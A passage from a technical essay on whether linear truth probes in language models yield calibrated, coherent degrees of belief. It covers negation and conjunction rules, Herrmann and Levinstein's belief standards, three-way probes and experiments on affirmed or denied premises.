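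The offset was also less of a problem for their probes, because the probability of an answer depends on how its score compares with that of the alternative answer to the same question. In the version their diagram shows, any offset shared by both scores cancels, as it would for a statement and its negation. A good calibration plot for such pairs therefore doesn't establish that the probe would be calibrated on single statements. The plot also comes without an ECE or Brier score, so it is hard to compare with the results of Bao and colleagues.

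A search found no studies that report a truth probe's calibration error or Brier score separately for affirmative, negated, conjunctive and disjunctive statements. The closest measurements concern language models' own answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, the three labels could be that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies.

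A claim that a given label applies is true a third of the time, and the other two kinds of claim are true two thirds of the time. Because these shares are known in advance, the average probability for each form can be checked against the share it should match. The table shows the differences for Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's probabilities come either from the first token of its answer or from a number it writes out.

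| Source of the probability | "The label is X" | "The label is not X" | "The label is either Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
| Qwen, written number | +0.009 | +0.046 | not tested |

These differences between averages are a cruder measure than ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. They still show that calibration can depend on the form of a claim even when the facts are the same. "The label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" describe the same event, but Qwen's first-token probability is on average 0.06 lower for the disjunction. Jev's probabilities are too high for single labels and too low for disjunctions, so no single offset could correct both.

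## Whether probe scores can be read as degrees of belief

To count as a language model's degree of belief, or credence, a probe's score of 0.9 must be calibrated and must also fit with the probabilities assigned to related statements. Philosophers call this fit coherence, and the simplest tests of it use statements containing "not", "and" or "or".

### Three rules and how to measure violations

Coherent credences in any two statements A and B obey these rules:

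P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Suppose P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8. The first rule sets P(not A) at 0.1. The second puts P(A and B) between 0.7 and 0.8. It can't exceed 0.8 because B is true whenever both are. It can't fall below 0.7 because A has a 10% chance of being false and B a 20% chance, which leaves at least 70% for both being true. The third rule makes P(A or B) equal to 1.7 minus P(A and B), so it lies between 0.9 and 1. If the two statements are independent, P(A and B) is 0.72 and P(A or B) is 0.98, but coherence doesn't require independence.

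Each rule gives a measure of violation:

- **Negation:** |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|
- **Conjunction:** the distance from P(A and B) to the nearest end of its permitted range, or 0 if it lies inside
- **Sum:** |P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)|

If a probe adds the log-odds of a statement's parts, parts scored 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.97 for both their conjunction and their disjunction. A conjunction can't be more probable than its less probable part, so its score is 0.17 too high (the conjunction violation). The scores for the conjunction and disjunction should also sum to 1.7, the total for the two parts, but they exceed it by about 0.25 (the sum violation). The disjunction's 0.97 is within its permitted range of 0.9 to 1, so testing only disjunctions would not reveal either violation.

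Inversion also makes the probe's scores incoherent as probabilities. In the earlier illustration from layer 7, the probe gave 0.98 to "Paris is in France" and 0.91 to "Paris is not in France". These add up to 1.89 instead of 1, a negation violation of 0.89. For Egypt, the two scores were 0.02 and 0.09, which add up to 0.11, so the violation is again 0.89.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) counts only the excess above 1, max(0, P(A) + P(not A) − 1), so it would miss the Egypt pair. That measure suits the paper's subject, which is whether a language model judges that a conclusion follows from some premises. A low total can be correct there, because often neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. It is an error for plain facts about cities, where one of the two statements is true.

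None of these measures requires truth labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe's probabilities for "even" and "not even" must still add up to 1.

### Calibration without coherence

A probe that always outputs 0.5 obeys all three rules but doesn't separate true statements from false ones. It breaks a fourth rule, that P(A) must equal P(A and B) + P(A and not B), since B is either true or false. For this probe, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1. Testing this rule requires conjunctions with a negated part, which the standard test sets don't contain.

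Calibrating a probe separately for each form doesn't make it coherent either. The table gives invented probabilities for ten facts.

| Number of facts | Affirmative statement | Probability, affirmative | Probability, negated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | true | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | true | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | false | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | true | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | false | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
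| 3 | false | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both affirmative and negated statements. Four of the five affirmative statements scored 0.8 are true, as is one of the five scored 0.2, and the proportions are the same for the negated statements. But for four of the ten facts, the two scores violate the negation rule by 0.6.

If probabilities are calibrated for both statements and their negations, the average for each set equals its share of true statements, so the two averages must add up to 1, as they do here. This can happen even when the probabilities in many individual pairs don't add up to 1, so a useful test has to compare each statement with its own negation.

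Replacing P(A) with ½[P(A) + 1 − P(not A)] makes a probe's scores satisfy the negation rule. In the table, this moves the four inconsistent facts to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The Brier score for affirmative statements improves from 0.16 to 0.124. But all the statements still at 0.8 are true and all those still at 0.2 are false, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.12. A probe corrected for coherence therefore needs recalibrating.

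### Truth, common belief and the model's own view

Even if a probe's scores were perfectly calibrated and coherent on a test set, we still wouldn't know what the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann trace this problem to the labels. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that they can label with confidence and that the model probably knows about. This excludes questions that people can't settle, such as whether a $15 minimum wage raises unemployment or whether ambition led Caesar to invade Gaul, even though a probe would be most useful for those. Among the statements that researchers can label, the true ones are almost the same as the ones that are easy to verify online, accepted by scientists or commonly believed, so the probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth.

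Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and identifies the animals by the ground. Photographs of cows on a beach can fix that classifier. The equivalent for truth is a true statement that few people believe. Corrections of popular misconceptions provide some, but nobody can label a statement as true before someone has recognised that it is. Also, if the labels include popular errors, a probe for common belief will fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

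Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's other conclusions about probes but largely accept this point. They expect their own probes to capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because language models learn mostly by imitating human text.

A probe's scores can obey every rule of probability without being the model's degrees of belief. For example, they would if the probe tracked what is true in a consistent novel where Paris is in Kenya. The negation rule, that the scores of a statement and its negation sum to 1, can rule out a probe that detects whether most people believe a statement. When opinion is evenly split, most people believe neither the statement nor its negation, so such a probe should give both a low score. A probe that detects what a typical well-informed writer would think could still pass this test.

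Levinstein and Herrmann's second argument is that training penalises the probe for bad probabilities, but not the language model. They imagine a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip. The forecasts are accurate, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes, and the uncle buys stocks based on his own beliefs.

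Platt scaling with a negative slope, which repairs an inverted probe, does the same thing as the forecaster. A calibrated probability is a good basis for the user's own credence, but the model's credence may differ. If a model were 99% confident in a group of claims of which 80% were true, a calibrated probe should output 0.8, which would not show the model's overconfidence. Calibration against the facts therefore can't be used to judge whether a probe reads the model's beliefs correctly.

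### Four standards for a belief representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and none is sufficient alone.

| Standard | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know. | CCS probes on LLaMA-30b were close to chance. |
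| Coherence | It obeys logic or the rules of probability, and rephrasing doesn't change it. | A probe gives high scores to both a statement and its negation. |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects. | The truth direction reverses from one subject to another. |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output. | The forecaster's predictions play no part in the uncle's decisions. |

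Accuracy should be tested only on suitable questions, just as an interpreter of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing claims that a model can't know, such as that the number of stars is even. A probe that gave this claim 0.97 would be a poor measure of credence, however well it did on claims about cities.

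Their coherence standard includes what they call richness, which requires the method to work on logical combinations of statements. A probe that works only on atomic statements therefore falls short even if it never contradicts itself. They also want a probe to give the same result for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" when the two parts are reversed. A probe that detects only whether the last part is true would give different results for the two versions whenever one part is true and the other false, and this failure can be found without truth labels.

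Uniformity is the most negotiable of the four criteria, because it is meant partly to make the representation useful to researchers. If truth always lay on the same axis but its direction flipped with the topic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods of reading it. They would still allow a method that reads conjunctions at a later layer than atomic statements, if a general account predicts which layer to read. By this standard, t_A is a poor candidate in any layer where it inverts, while t_G is still a possible one.

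Use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing what to take out in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the model was using that representation. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence of this kind, but they changed the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. A belief should also affect advice, plans and, in a deceptive model, the choice of lies. Those effects are hard to predict because nobody understands the model's whole computation.

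The standards don't include a threshold for how much incoherence is too much. They are most useful for showing which evidence is missing. A high AUROC, for example, bears on accuracy and, if it holds across topics, on uniformity, but not on use.

### A third category: neither true nor false

The negation rule assumes that either A or "not A" is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject this assumption for language models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They call a statement true for a model if the model's support for it reaches a threshold above 0.5, false if the model's support for its negation reaches that threshold, and neither if both fall short. They argue that support for a statement and support for its negation need not add up to 1, and that requiring them to would mean counting every unconfirmed statement as false.

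Uncertainty alone is no reason to give up the negation rule. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in "not A" obey the rule because they sum to 1, even though with a threshold of 0.7 A is neither true nor false for the model. A better reason comes from sentences like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", where both names are invented. On one view of language, neither this sentence nor its negation is true, so a probe should give both a low probability of truth. The rule then needs to be replaced by one with three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither". Negation should swap the first two and leave the third unchanged, so that 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

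Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a three-way linear probe, sAwMIL, which uses the vectors of all the tokens in a statement instead of only the last. It also uses conformal prediction, a method that marks cases where the evidence is too weak for a single label. Across 16 open models, they found that the signals for truth and falsehood are not always symmetric and that the models also have a distinct signal for "neither".

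Directions for "true" and "false" that aren't opposites don't by themselves imply two separate mechanisms. Suppose the average activations for true, false and neither statements are at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). True and false statements then differ along a single axis. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, −1), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, −1). The angle between them is about 113° instead of 180° because the third group lies off that axis.

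If all the statements in the "neither" class contain invented names, a probe can classify them by their unfamiliar words without detecting any lack of belief. Statements about real but very obscure places would test suspended judgment better.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used the same kind of probe for one of the most direct tests of coherence so far. The study covered 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion weights and three topics: city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions. A calibrated probe estimated the probabilities that a statement P, another statement x, and the conditional "Given x, P" were each true, false or neither.

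Their logic treats the conditional as neither true nor false when x is false, and otherwise gives it the same truth value as P. The conditional can therefore be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true can't exceed P's. Similar reasoning gives three more inequalities. For every model and topic, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the inequalities permit only a very narrow range. Together they require the conditional's probability of truth to be at most P's and at least P's minus the probability that x is false. If x has a 1% chance of being false, the range is one percentage point wide, and almost any measurement error will put the score outside it.

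The distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities is more informative. Its median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for definitions. These are root-mean-square adjustments over nine probabilities, so a distance of 0.062 could mean that two of them have to change by 0.13 and the other seven stay the same. The mass-mean probe was further from coherence. Dies and colleagues say this is because it was not designed to give calibrated three-way probabilities.

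A probe that ignored "Given x" and scored only P would also come close to coherence, because it could break only one of the four inequalities. But Dies and colleagues also found that the conditions affected the scores, so this cannot be the full explanation. For each statement the probe classed as believed, they calculated the share of conditions under which its probability stayed above the belief threshold. In the typical model, this share averaged 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medical statements, whereas it would be almost exactly 1 if the conditions had no effect.

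They also compared pairs of statements with similar probabilities and found that the model's answers usually changed more when a user objected if this share was lower. The difference was in the expected direction in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but only 11 of the confidence intervals excluded zero in that direction. This is modest evidence that the probe's numbers are related to the model's behaviour. The study tests conditionals, so violations of the "not", "and" and "or" rules defined above still need to be measured.

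No probe can classify every sentence correctly. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma considers a sentence that states that the truth probe scores it as false. The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so either score is wrong. He tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B that had classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, and the scores were scattered with no pattern. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the cause.

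Reading scores as credences resolves only some versions of the liar paradox. "This sentence is not true" can consistently get 0.5, since 0.5 = 1 − 0.5. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5", because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false. So no probe, linear or otherwise, can be right about every English sentence. This matters little for sentences about cities, and the same paradox would arise for a person if the sentence described that person's verdicts.

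### Premises that are affirmed or denied

Beliefs should also respond correctly to new information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by placing a premise, labelled correct or incorrect, before a hypothesis. In one dataset, SNLI, the statements describe a picture that the model isn't given. For example, a prompt might label the description "Four children are playing in some water" as correct, and the probe then scores the hypothesis that the children are wet. The other dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions.

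The relevant rule is the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(H given Q) P(Q) + P(H given not Q) P(not Q)

P(H) is therefore a weighted average and must lie between the two conditional probabilities. If affirming a premise makes the hypothesis more likely, denying the premise can't also make it more likely. The study's E3 error score measures violations of this rule as a multiple of the affirmed premise's effect. The table gives results for the most accurate logistic-regression probes in Llama-2-7B that were trained with affirmed premises.

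| Measure | EntailmentBank | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Supported hypothesis, premise affirmed | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supported hypothesis, premise denied | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| E3 (denial moves the hypothesis the same way as affirmation) | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Effect of a premise of random characters, relative to the real one | 0.52 | 0.57 |

On the science questions, denying the premise mostly changed the probe's scores as it should. On the picture descriptions, denying the premise had nearly the same effect as affirming it, so the probe still rated the hypothesis that the children are wet as likely after the prompt had called the supporting description incorrect. The probe was 94% accurate on affirmed premises, so testing only those would have missed this failure.

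Schouten and colleagues point out that a model might ignore the label and rely on its own view of the premise, in which case "correct" and "incorrect" could reasonably have the same effect. This is plausible for premises about science, where the model may already know that New York is in the northern hemisphere, but much less so for a description of a picture the model can't see. A description labeled "incorrect" still carries some information, since it may be wrong only about the number of children, but that hardly justifies a score of 0.81. More likely, the word "incorrect" changed the activations too little along the probe's direction.

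The last row shows a different kind of incoherence. A premise of random characters should not change the hypothesis's score, but on average it shifted the score about half as much as the real premise did. For the corresponding probes trained without premises, random characters shifted the score about as much as the real premise.

Schouten and colleagues' study can't test the negation rule, because the averaging formula given earlier, which they use to compute each probability, always makes the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1.

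They also looked for evidence that the model uses the information probes detect. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the representation of an affirmed premise towards "false" along a probe's direction. The probe's probabilities for hypotheses the premise supported fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and those for hypotheses it contradicted rose. Information along this direction therefore affects how the model processes later sentences. But they used the same direction to intervene and to measure the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

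### A bad probe or an incoherent model

If the language model itself is inconsistent, as Bao and colleagues argue, even an accurate probe will give incoherent scores. Some models' answers support this view. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models answer equivalent versions of a question consistently. Without worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of propositional-logic items but on only 50% of those with nested negations. However, a model's activations may be more consistent than its answers.

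*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. A fixed mixture of coherent views is itself coherent, so a mixture alone doesn't explain incoherence. Suppose one view gives A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.4, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture gives 0.84 to A and 0.16 to "not A". These add up to 1, and would stop doing so only if the wording changed the weights. If adding "not" shifted the weights to 0.5 each, "not A" would get 0.325 and the total would be 1.165. On this account, we need to explain why a change of wording favours a different view.

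A second reply is that people are incoherent too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein agree, and require only enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful. Their standard allows small violations, like most of those that Dies and colleagues measured, but not a probe that gives 0.98 to a statement and 0.91 to its negation. If a person agreed with both, we would naturally conclude that they had misheard or misunderstood one of them.

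The choice of layer may also be at fault, but researchers need to decide how they will choose the layer before they test coherence. If they can pick a different layer for each form of statement afterwards, some combination of layers is likely to look coherent by luck.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a second probe on affirmative and negated statements, applying it to new facts, and asking the model directly about the same facts.

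| Second probe | Model's answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| coherent | coherent | The first probe was at fault. |
| coherent | incoherent | The activations contain consistent information, but the answers don't reflect it. |
| incoherent | coherent | The probe reads from the wrong layer or token, or misses the relevant feature. |
| incoherent | incoherent about the same facts | The model's own representation is inconsistent. |

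In the last row, it matters whether the probe and the model fail on the same facts. A bad probe and an unreliable model could both be incoherent for unrelated reasons, but they would then tend to fail on different facts.

A probe can give coherent scores without measuring what the model believes. The labels in a truth dataset are always consistent, so any probe that reproduces them perfectly is coherent too, whatever the model believes. The informative cases are the statements that the probe gets wrong. If it gives 0.8 to the false statement "Oslo is in Sweden" and that score reflects a belief, it should give about 0.2 to "Oslo is not in Sweden", and no more than that to any conjunction that includes the negation. The model should also make the same mistake when someone asks it which country to visit to see Oslo. Errors that stay consistent across negations, conjunctions and disjunctions,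 and that also affect the model's answers, would be better evidence of belief than correct scores, because the labels can't explain them.

An offset error makes the probe accept both a false statement and its true negation. TTPD's errors on the city sets look more like offset errors than mistaken beliefs about geography. Scoring each of those statements together with its negation would show which kind of error they are.
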